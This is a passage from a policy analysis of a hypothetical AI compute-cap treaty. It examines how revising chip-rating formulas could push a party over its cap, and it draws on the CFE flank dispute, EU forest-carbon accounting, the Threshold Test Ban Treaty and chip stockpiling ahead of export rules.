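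If an alteration takes a while to reverse, random checks can show whether it has lasted. The sample of 300 that would probably reveal missing chips would be just as likely to reveal restored ones if B had restored 1 per cent of its altered stock. That 1 per cent is 4,000 chips, worth only 1,600 units, so B could gain little by restoring a few at a time. Sampling offers much less protection if B leaves the treaty and restores everything at once.

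The CFE rules required states to present each tank or aircraft for destruction as one complete assembly, so that they could not pass off parts of derelict machines as a genuine one. Inspectors should similarly test a sample of chips before alteration, because otherwise an owner could submit dead chips and hide the working ones elsewhere. The CFE states could keep many of the parts they removed, but a compute treaty should require owners to hand over or destroy any switches and cables whose absence lowers a rating.

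### Chips cut down at the factory

Manufacturers have sold slower versions of their chips for years. Nvidia's H800 had 400-gigabyte-per-second links, compared with 900 for the H100, and the H20 has 41 per cent fewer cores than the H100. These chips do not raise the same doubts as altered ones, because the manufacturer makes the change once in the design or on the production line, every chip of the model has it, and the owner never had the full version. Inspectors can buy or borrow a few, test them thoroughly and apply the result to the whole model. With B's 400,000 Zs, staff would have to alter each chip in a working data centre, and their employer would prefer the chips to be fast.

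Manufacturers sell some chips with part of the hardware disabled, but users can sometimes turn it back on. Some buyers of AMD's Radeon HD 6950, a graphics card launched in December 2010, turned on its disabled cores by loading the firmware of the more expensive HD 6970. A treaty should therefore give a cut-down model a lower rating only if the manufacturer has physically disabled the hardware.

A compute treaty could handle this difference with the CFE treaty's two kinds of list. Factory versions could go on an open list, like the CFE list for existing types. Adding a version would require specifications, a sample for testing and a decision within a set time. Altered chips could be limited to a closed list of models, with a fixed number per party. The parties would settle the models and numbers before they knew which chips the next formula would penalise.

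## When a revision puts a party over its cap

Suppose the parties recount every chip on one day, leave the cap at 1,000,000 units and agree on no transition. Party B then holds 1,160,000 units, 160,000 over the cap, without having bought any new chips. Whether B has broken the treaty depends mostly on how the treaty words the cap. General treaty law protects B less than its complaint might suggest.

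### Whether the excess is a breach

The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials have long accepted most of it as customary law.

Under Article 28, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ceased to exist, before the treaty entered into force for that state. B's purchases are past acts, so the new formula cannot make them unlawful. But a cap limits what a party holds, and B still holds the chips after the revision. Article 28 would help B only with chips it got rid of before the revision.

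B could also argue that it never agreed to the new formula. Under Article 40, an amendment to a treaty with many parties does not bind a party that stays out of the amending agreement. The old text still applies between that party and the others, so A would have to judge B by the old ratings. But a treaty can override this rule, and a compute treaty probably would, because governments would not want to ask their legislatures to ratify every new chip rating. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, changes to technical definitions go through unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes them. If B had joined a treaty with such a procedure, it would have accepted the resulting changes in advance.

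The answer matters because, under Article 60, violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose is a material breach, which in a treaty between two states entitles the other side to suspend or terminate the whole agreement. The cap is probably the most essential provision of a compute treaty. A technical committee that changes a formula could therefore unintentionally give A legal grounds to leave the treaty.

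B has few defences in general law. It can plead impossibility only if something indispensable to performing the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed. It can plead a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, and parties that agreed to a revision procedure plainly foresaw revisions.

The treaty itself therefore has to distinguish a violation from a recorded excess, which would be the amount by which a revision alone puts a party over its cap. The party would have to declare the excess and reduce it by set dates, and would be in violation only if it hid the excess, added to it or missed a date. Similarly, states with too many tanks in 1992 broke the CFE treaty's limits only if they still had too many after 40 months.

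A revision should not excuse an excess that already existed. Suppose B had held 1,050,000 old units, with the same mix of chips. It would have been 50,000 over its cap before the revision, and its total after the revision would be 1,353,333 new units. The original violation equals 64,444 new units (50,000 × 1.289). Only the remaining 288,889 units over the cap would be a recorded excess.

### Which chips to give up

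To get down to its cap, B has to retire 200,000 Z chips, 266,667 W chips or a mix of the two. At the old ratings, removing 160,000 units would have taken 266,667 Z chips or 320,000 W chips.

B will want to give up the chips that earn the least for each unit they free under the cap. Suppose a W earns its owner $1,000 a year and a Z earns $1,250.

| Chip | Earnings per chip | Earnings per old unit | Earnings per new unit |
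|---|---|---|---|
| Z | $1,250 | $2,083 | $1,563 |
| W | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,667 |

B would have given up Ws first under the old formula, but under the new one it gives up Zs, which costs it 250 million dollars a year, compared with 267 million for Ws. The choice changes because a Z now takes up 1.33 times as much of the cap as a W, up from 1.2 times. Any owner for whom a Z is worth between 1.2 and 1.33 Ws will also switch from giving up Ws to giving up Zs.

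Which chips B retires also depends on what they are for. A Z is 1.2 times as fast as a W, and a laboratory that mainly trains models would value the two roughly in that proportion and retire its Zs. A company that serves many users at once makes more use of the Z's memory and might keep it. If B retires only Zs, its remaining chips have the combined speed of 780,000 X chips, compared with about 767,000 if it retires only Ws. Because the formula penalises memory, B has an incentive to retire Zs and keep slightly more of the raw speed that matters for training.

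### Seven remedies and their costs

Scrapping chips is the most obvious remedy, but B has several others. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100-equivalents at 500,000 dollars, so replacing 160,000 units would cost about 5 billion dollars. Used chips would sell for less, so this is an upper estimate of B's loss from destroying them.

| Remedy | What B gives up | What A has to worry about |
|---|---|---|
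| Destroy chips | 200,000 Zs | Very little, once inspectors have certified it |
| Export chips | 200,000 Zs, less the sale price | Buyers outside the treaty |
| Power chips down under seal | The use of 200,000 Zs while they age | B breaking the seals |
| Alter chips | Half the rating of 400,000 Zs | B restoring them |
| Buy headroom | Money or some other concession | A permanently higher cap for B |
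| Temporary excess allowance | New purchases until the excess is gone | Requests for more time |
| Waiver | Nothing | B staying 16 per cent over the cap |

Destroying chips takes time, so a treaty has to specify whether chips awaiting destruction still count. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* let a state leave out decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal, but only up to 1 per cent of its holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. Under the same rule, B could leave out at most 16,000 chips at a time, 1 per cent of its stock, and any others would count until B had destroyed them.

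Exporting chips moves computing power without reducing it. Under an unchanged cap, A has 68,000 units of headroom after the revision, enough for 85,000 Zs. B would have to send the other 115,000 to countries outside the treaty. During the last months of the CFE negotiations, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 weapons east of the Urals, where the limits would not apply. A history on the Federation of American Scientists site says the moves were legal but their size disturbed the other states, some of which suspected an attempt to get round the treaty. The CFE treaty also excluded equipment awaiting export from its limits if the owner kept it separate. A state that reported an unusually high number of such items for more than two years running had to explain why if asked.

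Storage under seal suits an owner that expects the cap to rise or the treaty to end. CFE storage sites needed a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates, and apart from small numbers under maintenance, equipment could leave only after 42 days' notice. A hall of stored chips could have sealed doors and an electricity meter that inspectors can read. Stored tanks still counted towards a state's overall ceiling, but were exempt from a lower ceiling on equipment in active units. For storage to help a party over its cap, a compute treaty would also need two limits, perhaps 1,000,000 units for B's running chips and 1,160,000 for all the chips it owns.

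Owners of equipment in such a category tend to push to get it back. In 1996 the CFE states agreed to examine letting all stored weapons rejoin active units. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) would have replaced the alliance limits with national ones. It allowed only a partial return, in which a state could raise its active ceiling by one tank if it lowered its total ceiling by four. At that rate B could bring at most 32,000 of its 160,000 stored units back into use, and it would have to give up the other 128,000.

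The same agreement shows how a market in headroom could work. A state could raise its national ceiling only if it gave 90 days' notice and another state lowered its own ceiling in the same category and told all parties that it consented. Increases above a set size in any five-year period needed the consent of all parties. The agreement never entered into force, because NATO members held back ratification over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. In a treaty between two rivals, A would be the only possible seller. Even if A sold B all 68,000 of its spare units, B would still be 92,000 over its cap.

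A waiver is legally simple if all the parties agree, because Article 57 of the Vienna Convention lets them suspend a treaty's operation for one party at any time. Article 58 also lets some of the parties suspend provisions among themselves, but not if that affects the rights of the others. Suspending a compute cap usually would, because a third country has as much interest in B's total as A has.

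A temporary allowance disadvantages A less than a waiver does, because it has an end date and bans additions. It also has the best-documented history of the remedies.

### Russia's tanks on the flanks

The CFE treaty, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1990, limited how much equipment each alliance could keep near its northern and southern edges, an area called the flank zone. After the Soviet Union broke up the next year, its successor states divided its share of the equipment allowed there, which left Russia with strict limits on what it could station around Leningrad and in the North Caucasus.

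As in B's case, a limit agreed in one situation had become much more restrictive in another, but this was not a metric revision because nobody had changed the limits or the way of counting tanks. In September 1993 Boris Yeltsin asked Western leaders to help modify the treaty. According to a second account on the Federation of American Scientists site, the Russian ambassador argued that international law allowed states to suspend obligations after a radical change of circumstances. Ukraine supported him, because the rule made it base 60 per cent of its forces on 40 per cent of its territory. Turkey and Norway, which bordered the Russian districts concerned, objected strongly. The other states were unwilling to reopen a treaty they were still carrying out.

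In December 1994 Russia sent troops into Chechnya, and its forces in the region soon far exceeded the limits. At the deadline of 17 November 1995, Russia met its national totals but not its flank limits, and the parties said in a joint statement that it was out of compliance. Two months earlier Russia had rejected a NATO plan to shrink the flank zone, but that plan became the basis of the settlement that all 30 states adopted in Vienna on 31 May 1996.

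The settlement kept Russia's original flank limits but applied them to a smaller area, moving the Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan regions and part of Rostov out of the zone. A second set of limits covered the whole old zone. Walkling's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* lists the two sets side by side.

| Limits on Russia | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
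|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits, for the smaller zone from May 1999 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Freeze from May 1996, for the old zone | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Limits from May 1999, for the old zone | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |

The freeze was set at the level Russia had declared that January. The original terms would have required Russia to remove 4,356 pieces of equipment from the old zone. The new terms required it to remove 816, less than a fifth as many, and gave it three more years to do so. If B got the same relief, it would have to remove about 30,000 units, or 37,500 Z chips.

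Russia accepted several conditions in return. *Final Document of the First Conference* (Overheid.nl, 1996) limits the armoured vehicles Russia could keep in each region leaving the zone, so that it could not mass them all in one place. Russia had to report its equipment in the old zone every six months and accept up to ten extra inspections a year, at the inspecting state's expense. Under the same document, no state that was within its limits on 1 January 1996 gained a right to exceed them.

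Russia still exceeded its flank limits "as a legal matter" during the freeze because the new map needed every party's approval, according to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's report in the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997). Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows of a breach and agrees that the treaty continues in operation may lose the right to invoke that breach later. By stating that Russia was still over its limits, the United States presumably kept that right in case the settlement collapsed.

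The CFE flank agreement nearly failed. Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan feared that Russia would station its surplus equipment on their territory, and each attached a statement to the final document. Jamestown Foundation's *Is the CFE Agreement Unraveling?* reports that few states had ratified the agreement by early 1997, so the parties had to move the deadline from December to 15 May. The US Senate approved it on 14 May, after adding conditions to protect the four countries.

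The agreement contained the excess for about three years, until a second war in Chechnya took Russia over its limits again in the autumn of 1999. The adapted treaty signed that November gave Russia still more room in the Caucasus, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) notes, but it never took effect because of the quarrel over Russian troops in neighbouring countries. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007.

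### Forests that stopped absorbing carbon

The European Union's rules on land use are a closer parallel to a change of measurement. They require member states to increase the amount of carbon that forests and soils absorb, and that amount comes from national inventories that governments keep revising. A 2023 law set an EU-wide target of 310 million tonnes of net absorption in 2030. Based on 2020 inventory data, Finland's share was about 17.8 million tonnes and Germany's about 30.8 million.

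New data undermined both numbers. In December 2022 Finland's statistics office published preliminary figures in which the country's land-use sector was a net source of emissions in 2021, for the first time in its records. Heavy logging was one cause, and new field measurements showed trees growing more slowly than the older inventory had suggested. Later recalculations, partly of emissions from drained peat soils, changed the figures again. In Germany, the national forest inventory published in October 2024 found that forests had lost 41.5 million tonnes of carbon since 2017, equal to about 152 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Earlier reports had assumed the forests were still absorbing carbon. After the recalculation, a land sector that had looked close to balance was a source of tens of millions of tonnes a year.

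EU law protects governments from part of this. A country's binding target for 2030 is an improvement on its average for 2016 to 2018. That average comes from the inventory the country submits in 2032, not the one used when the target was set. If a better method changes every year's figure by the same amount, the target therefore moves too, as with the corrected forest levels under the Kyoto Protocol.

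Restating the baseline removes the effect of a changed method but not the effect of a real decline that the old method missed. Suppose a country absorbed 15 million tonnes a year in the base period, believes it still does, and must reach 18 million. A new inventory then shows that its forests began to die after 2018 and that it now emits 5 million tonnes. The baseline stays at 15 million, and the gap grows from 3 million tonnes to 23 million. Germany's case is largely of this kind, because drought and bark beetles did most of their damage after 2018. Chips do not decay in this way, so a compute treaty would usually face only the easier problem of a changed method. The harder problem would arise if a recount found undeclared chips.

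The remedies are weaker than they look. For 2021 to 2025, a country with a shortfall can buy surplus absorption from another member state, and only Finland has an extra allowance. The EU deducts any remaining shortfall from what the country may emit from transport, buildings and farming. But countries can buy only if others have a surplus, and the EU's whole land sector absorbed only about 200 million tonnes in 2023. Finnish estimates of the cost have reached billions of euros, and in 2025 the Finnish and Swedish governments pressed the European Commission for looser rules. The dispute is likely to continue, because the accounts for 2021 to 2025 are not due until March 2027.

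A market in headroom would fail in the same way if a new formula raised the rating of a chip that most parties owned. Those parties would all need headroom at the same time, and few would have any to sell.

### The 150-kiloton test limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They planned to check each other's tests from a distance with seismometers. The method has two steps, which van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe. Analysts first calculate the explosion's magnitude, M, from the waves that reach stations around the world. They then convert it into a yield, q, with a formula of this form:

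M = a + b × log q + c

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, and c corrects for the rock under the test site. The Americans had derived the formula mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock in the upper mantle weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal. Without the correction, analysts overestimate the yield of Soviet tests by a factor of 10^(c ÷ b). The American values were secret, but if b were 0.8 and c were 0.3, the factor would be about 2.4, and a test estimated at 300 kilotons would have been 127.

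Officials had known since the 1960s that the Nevada formula could overstate yields elsewhere. It put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. But the government did not correct its estimates of Soviet tests until 1977, after the limit had taken effect, and tests that had looked like violations then became compliant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and pointed out that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit.

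The Reagan administration called Soviet violations "likely" while scientists argued that the correction was still too small. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, a journal article on the larger tests from 1976 to 1982, used surface waves instead, which are less sensitive to the hot rock, and confirmed a large difference between the sites. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates by about a fifth. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the claims of cheating on a failure to account properly for geology.

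Van der Vink and Paine found that with the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been within the limit. They also argued that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a ban, so that judgement about motives deserves some caution, but the seismological finding does not depend on it.

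Under the original treaty, each side was to give the other the true yields of two tests at each of its sites, which would have determined the correction. But this was to happen on ratification, which Washington did not seek, so the two governments exchanged the data only in June 1988. That year each also measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with leading to ratification in December 1990.

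### Why some excesses become quarrels

The negotiators in Vienna argued about how many tanks Russia should be allowed, but nobody seriously disputed how many it had, because Russia had declared the numbers and other states could inspect the bases. In the dispute over nuclear tests, one side knew the yields and the other estimated them with a secret formula, so neither government could show the other that it was right. Every American revision looked political to somebody. The flank dispute ended less than three years after Russia raised it. The argument over yields lasted well over a decade and ended soon after both sides had measured the same explosions.

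For B, this means that A must be able to reproduce the 160,000 figure from a published formula and a register it can inspect. If the rating depends on speed tests that only A's engineers have run, B will probably suspect that A designed the revision to target B's chips. Running the tests jointly before the new ratings take effect would be easier than settling that dispute later. The test ban treaty also tolerated one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, because nobody can predict a yield exactly. Measured chip ratings would need a similar margin, though 1 or 2 per cent would not help a party that is 16 per cent over.

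Freezing the excess made it easier for other states to wait. From May 1996 Russia could not add to its forces in the old zone, regardless of ratification, and the other parties could see more of what was there. Without a freeze, the side over the limit benefits from every month of negotiation. The EU cannot freeze a forest in the same way, which is one reason its problem has kept growing.

The flank agreement had two weaknesses that a compute treaty could easily repeat. First, it gave Russia relief partly by shifting the burden onto four smaller neighbours, who nearly blocked it and whose quarrel with Moscow outlasted it. If B exports or rents out chips under a settlement with A, a third country could bear a similar burden. Second, the agreement did nothing about why Russia wanted the tanks there, so Russia exceeded its limits again in the next war. A new rating for B's chips will not reduce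 its demand for computing power. A temporary allowance would therefore have to let B replace old chips with better ones of the same total rating. If B could only reduce its stock, its government would have a strong reason to spend the period lobbying for a higher cap.

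## Stockpiling, anticipation and vetoes

A party that expects a revision to go against it can act long before the revision takes effect, because new formulas take months to negotiate and engineers can usually tell early which chips will gain or lose. How that party responds depends on the rule for installed chips.

### Buying before the revision

Suppose each installed chip keeps its old rating after a revision. If B learns that the rating of its Z chip will rise from 0.6 to 0.8, it should buy now, because its headroom allows 41,667 more Zs before the revision than after it. A should wait to buy its Y chips, whose rating is about to fall from 2.5 to 2.4. A might also use its spare 50,000 units to buy 83,333 Zs before their rating rises.

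Under a recount, the same purchase could be a mistake:

| Rule | B's headroom if it waits | B's headroom if it first buys 166,667 Zs |
|---|---|---|
| Old ratings for individual chips | 100,000 | 0 |
| Recount, unchanged cap | −160,000 | −293,333 |
| Recount, own ratio | 128,889 | 0 |
| Recount, common factor | −29,189 | −152,137 |

With an unchanged cap or a common factor, every Z that B adds before the revision increases its excess, so B has good reason not to add any. The own-ratio rule encourages a small rush, since B can add 166,667 Zs before the revision but only 161,111 after it. The rule also has a loophole, because each party's new cap depends on the chips it holds on revision day. A could buy 83,333 Zs to raise its cap from 981,053 to 998,667, then sell them and keep the higher cap.

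The incentive to stockpile a chip before a revision grows with the change in its rating. The memory limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues raised the effective rating of Nvidia's H20 about eightfold. A country with 1,000 units of headroom could have added about 6,700 H20s under the old measure and about 830 under the new one.

### Orders ahead of export rules

Chinese companies have faced this choice three times since 2023, with American export rules in place of a treaty revision.

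In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. According to Data Center Dynamics (2023), the firms placed the orders amid fears of new restrictions, with $1 billion for about 100,000 A800s to arrive that year and $4 billion for chips in 2024. All the coverage goes back to the Financial Times report, which cited several unnamed people, according to the Reuters account in Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation, saying that such firms spend billions a year on equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, 2023).

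The fears proved justified in October 2023, when Washington restricted the A800 and told Nvidia that the rule took effect immediately. Fortune (2023) cites a report that Chinese companies' orders for 2024 exceeded 5 billion dollars and now faced cancellation, so most of the chips they had ordered were never stockpiled.

*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying extra high-bandwidth memory from Samsung since early that year. Three sources described the stockpiling, but only one said that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. The United States restricted exports of the memory to China that December.

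The best evidence comes from the H20, because Nvidia later published its own sales figures. Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, reported for The Information that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban. The report relied on two people with direct knowledge of the transactions (Priyanka.G, 2025, *Chinese firms place $16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*). Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in all of 2024, for around $12 billion (Fortune, 2025).

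The licence requirement arrived on 9 April 2025. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of 4.6 billion dollars in the quarter up to that point, and another 2.5 billion dollars of H20s that it could not ship. At the 2024 price of about 12,000 dollars each, the sales amount to roughly 380,000 chips. Nvidia made them in about ten weeks, twice the 2024 average of 2.3 billion dollars per ten weeks. Some of the increase would have happened anyway. The H20 only began shipping in volume during 2024, and Fortune attributes the surge to demand for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

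Demand explains the hurry less well. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, based on Nikkei Asia's reporting, says that the three companies asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May, and had been preparing since 2024 for a possible ban. The sources are again unnamed, but Nvidia's figures fit their account that several billion dollars' worth of chips arrived and the rest did not.

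Under a compute treaty, how much a rush like this mattered would depend on how the chips were rated. For example, 380,000 H20s are about 57,000 H100-equivalents by TPP and about 456,000 by memory.

A cap would limit a rush to stockpile more than export rules do. The Chinese companies could order as many chips as they could afford, whereas B can add only what fits in its headroom. Parts are harder to control. CNAS reports that Huawei probably obtained nearly three million TSMC-made chips through a front company for its Ascend 910B processors. A treaty that counted only finished accelerators would not count such a stock until Huawei assembled it into accelerators.

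### The case against relief

Grandfathering rewards stockpiling, which is one reason to refuse it. Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow gave a more general reason in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that the risk of a change in the law is much like any other business risk. Governments normally leave investors to bear those risks, and he saw little reason to treat legal change differently. Matthew Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits the article with overturning the conventional wisdom of its time.

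Kaplow's *Transition Policy* (2003) explains the reasoning more fully, using the example of floods. If the government compensates everyone whose house floods, people build too many houses beside rivers, because they keep the benefit in dry years and the government covers their losses in wet ones. Without compensation, they build less where floods are more likely. Likewise, a manufacturer that expects to bear the cost of a ban will make less of a product that may turn out to be dangerous, while one that expects an exemption will make too much. Owners who dislike the remaining risk can insure against it or spread it among many shareholders.

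The chip example has the same structure. Suppose B has 60,000 units to fill. It can buy 100,000 Zs, which earn $125 million a year at the $1,250 per chip assumed earlier, or 120,000 Ws, which earn $120 million at $1,000 each. If the revision recounts installed chips and leaves the cap unchanged, the Zs take up 80,000 units and the Ws 72,000. To free the extra 8,000 units, B must give up 10,000 Zs elsewhere, which costs it $12.5 million a year. The Zs therefore earn B $5 million a year more than the Ws before the revision and $7.5 million a year less after it. If the chips last five years, Ws are the better purchase when B expects the revision within three years. If installed chips keep their old ratings, Zs are the better purchase until the day of the revision.

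Kaplow applies the argument to gains as well, since taxing away a windfall discourages people from preparing for a good reform. On this view A should keep the 18,000 units of headroom it gains from a recount, because the better formula favours its chips.

Masur and Nash (2010) describe the two usual kinds of relief as grandfathering, which lets people carry on as before, and paying them for stopping. Both weaken the incentive to anticipate rule changes, but payment at least ends the harmful activity. Kaplow ranks delay below grandfathering because it also leaves time for new investment under the old rule. He notes that investors may hurry to qualify, especially if they expect to keep the old treatment after the deadline.

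His argument explicitly assumes that the reform is a good one and that everybody knows the transition rule in advance and believes the government will follow it. He also sets aside accounting changes. If a country moves its tax year from July to January without any adjustment, it taxes six months either twice or not at all, and nobody intended either result.

A metric revision can be either kind of change. If the parties learn that memory makes a chip more dangerous than they had thought, the Z resembles a product that turned out to be harmful, and B should have borne some of that risk. If they only refine how they count one chip in terms of another, B's loss is closer to the double-taxed six months. Most revisions would probably mix the two, so the question is hard to settle by principle.

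### Replies

Steven Shavell (2008) points out in *On Optimal Legal Change* that people have already spent money complying with the old rule. Changing the rule makes them spend more, while society gains only the difference between the old protection and the new. He concludes that rules should therefore change less often, and that exempting past behaviour is sometimes right. This argument fits B's chips well because the old cap already limited them. Recounting them would add only the safety gained by removing 160,000 units, and would cost B 250 million dollars a year.

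A second reply, which Kaplow himself discusses, concerns abuse. A government could raise a great deal of money without discouraging investment by seizing everyone's capital once, if people believed its promise never to do so again. They have no reason to believe it, so investors stay away and the country is worse off. Kaplow distinguishes a seizure from an ordinary reform by asking whether it would be good for people to see it coming. Treaty parties could apply the same test to a formula. Expecting a memory term does some good if it leads B's engineers to design less dangerous chips, but if they expect A to propose whatever term happens to hurt Huawei's latest product, they will hide chips or build spare ones.

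The difference between a state and an investor matters more than either reply. A factory owner can lobby against a new rule but cannot veto it, whereas B can. B can also leave the treaty, as Russia left the CFE treaty in 2023 after giving the required 150 days' notice. And a country cannot buy insurance against losing a tenth of its computing power to a rival.

A veto also removes the incentive Kaplow wanted to protect. B has no need to avoid Zs if it can block any revision that would make it regret them. It may even want more of them, because a larger stock means a larger loss from the revision and a stronger claim to relief in return for its vote. Kaplow makes the same point about lobbyists, who work harder for a privilege if they expect compensation when it ends.

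### Who would refuse what

If A and B can each veto a revision, as the United States and China can in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the old formula stays in force until both accept a new one. The table gives the most that A and B could hold, in new units, under each outcome if A fills its headroom with Ys and B fills its with Zs.

| Outcome | A's maximum | B's maximum | B's lead | Who refuses |
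|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula stays | 980,000 | 1,293,333 | 32% | Nobody has to agree |
| Old ratings for individual chips | 982,000 | 1,260,000 | 28% | A |
| Recount, own ratio | 981,053 | 1,288,889 | 31% | A |
| Recount, common factor | 1,130,811 | 1,130,811 | None | B |
| Recount, unchanged cap | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | None | B |

B refuses the unchanged cap because it would have to shed 160,000 units. It refuses the common factor because it would have to shed 29,189 while A gained room for 83,000 Ys. A refuses separate caps because the treaty would then formalize B's lead.

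A objects that keeping old ratings would make the register understate B's stock by 260,000 units. The same error remains if A votes no, because the old formula understates the same chips. The old formula would also understate every Z that B buys afterwards, so refusing leaves A slightly worse off. Refusing makes sense as a bargaining position, or if A's legislature would rather tolerate a known error than approve one.

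B's preferences are almost the reverse. Its maximum is highest if the current formula is kept, followed by the own ratio, old ratings, the common factor and, last, an unchanged cap. If A cares about relative strength, it prefers the two equal caps most and the current formula least. If both sides cared only about relative strength, no revision could win both votes.

The prospect of A leaving the treaty might persuade B. If A's computing power then tripled in a year, as America's historically has, its 932,000 units would become about 2.8 million. Scrapping 36,487 Zs to meet the common factor would seem a small loss by comparison. But A would have to be willing to leave, and a country that signed because it feared superintelligence would be reluctant to do so.

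More members would make it harder to agree on revisions. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly, though they expect the Executive Council might expand. If each member had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a given revision, two members would both accept it 64 per cent of the time, and all five members of a larger group would accept it 33 per cent of the time.

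### What could win both votes

The parties could agree on the transition rule for installed chips when they sign, before they know whom a revision will hurt. For example, two countries might each hold 900,000 units under a cap of 1,000,000, knowing that a future revision will raise one country's ratings by 30 per cent and that each is equally likely to be affected. Under the common factor, both caps become 1,150,000. The country with the higher ratings then has 1,170,000 units and must retire less than 2 per cent of its stock, while the other's headroom rises from 100,000 to 250,000, so both might well accept the risk when they sign.

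But the parties already know that TPP ignores memory and whose chips have plenty of it, so the first revision would have to be part of the original bargain. Later revisions are harder to predict. CNAS reports an estimate in which a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Chinese chip production. If the shortage lasted, China's next chips might have little memory relative to their speed, and a memory term would then lower their ratings.

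Even if A and B agree on a transition rule, either can still veto the formula. The treaty could get round this by borrowing from the World Trade Organization's dispute rules, under which a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The technical body's formula would then be adopted unless A and B both objected. Neither is likely to accept this without a fixed transition rule, and they might refuse even with one.

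If old ratings survive, the treaty can set an earlier cut-off date, limiting them to chips that were in the register before anyone proposed the revision. B's 166,667 rushed Zs would then count at 0.8, bringing its total to 1,033,333, which is over the cap, so B would gain nothing by hurrying. The Basel Committee similarly used the day it announced its new requirements as the cut-off for old bank capital.

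The cut-off date has to be earlier than the first rumours of a revision, as well as the proposal. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory most of a year before the American rule. But a cut-off a year back also applies to chips that owners bought in good faith. If the stock triples every year, chips installed in the past year make up two thirds of the total, so the result would be close to a full recount. If the cap already binds and owners replace a fifth of their chips each year, only about a fifth would lose their old ratings. Cut-off dates therefore work best in an older treaty whose cap already binds. Because owners order chips so far ahead, they will ask for the order date to count instead of the installation date, but a contract is easier to backdate than a register entry.

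**Packages of revisions.** A revision that raises B's ratings is easier to pass alongside one that raises A's. Suppose A's Y chips have unusually fast links and the parties also add a term for link speed, so that the Y's rating rises to 2.7 instead of falling to 2.4. A's total becomes 986,000. The common factor is then 1.16, and both caps are 1,160,000. B holds exactly that amount, so it scraps nothing, and A has 174,000 units of headroom. B has still lost its headroom, so it would want something else as well.

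B could be offered money. Under a 1993 agreement, the United States bought fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons-grade uranium for about 17 billion dollars over twenty years. Replacing B's 160,000 units would cost far less, about 5 billion dollars. B could also be offered export licences, but CNAS points out that the United States can change its January 2026 rule for the H200 at any time, so B would value them less than if they were secure.

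Packages risk turning ratings into concessions. If the Y gets 2.7 because B needed A's total to be higher, and not because fast links matter that much, the formula no longer measures computing power and the next revision will have a worse starting point.

**A minimum size.** Shavell's argument suggests leaving the formula alone until a better one would change some party's total by, say, 10 per cent. The parties would then avoid a fight over every small improvement, but the improvements would accumulate into one large revision. In the earlier example of four 3 per cent revisions, B is still within its cap after the third, at about 983,000 units, and has time to adjust before the fourth. A single revision of 12.6 per cent puts B over its cap in one step, and B will probably vote against it.

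A limit on the size of each revision might work better. If no revision could raise any chip's rating by more than 10 per cent, no single revision could push a party over its cap if it kept a tenth of the cap free. B would go from 900,000 units to at most 990,000. The Z's rating would need three revisions to rise from 0.6 to almost 0.8. With a revision every two years, the third would come four years after the first, and the register would undercount B's chips until then.
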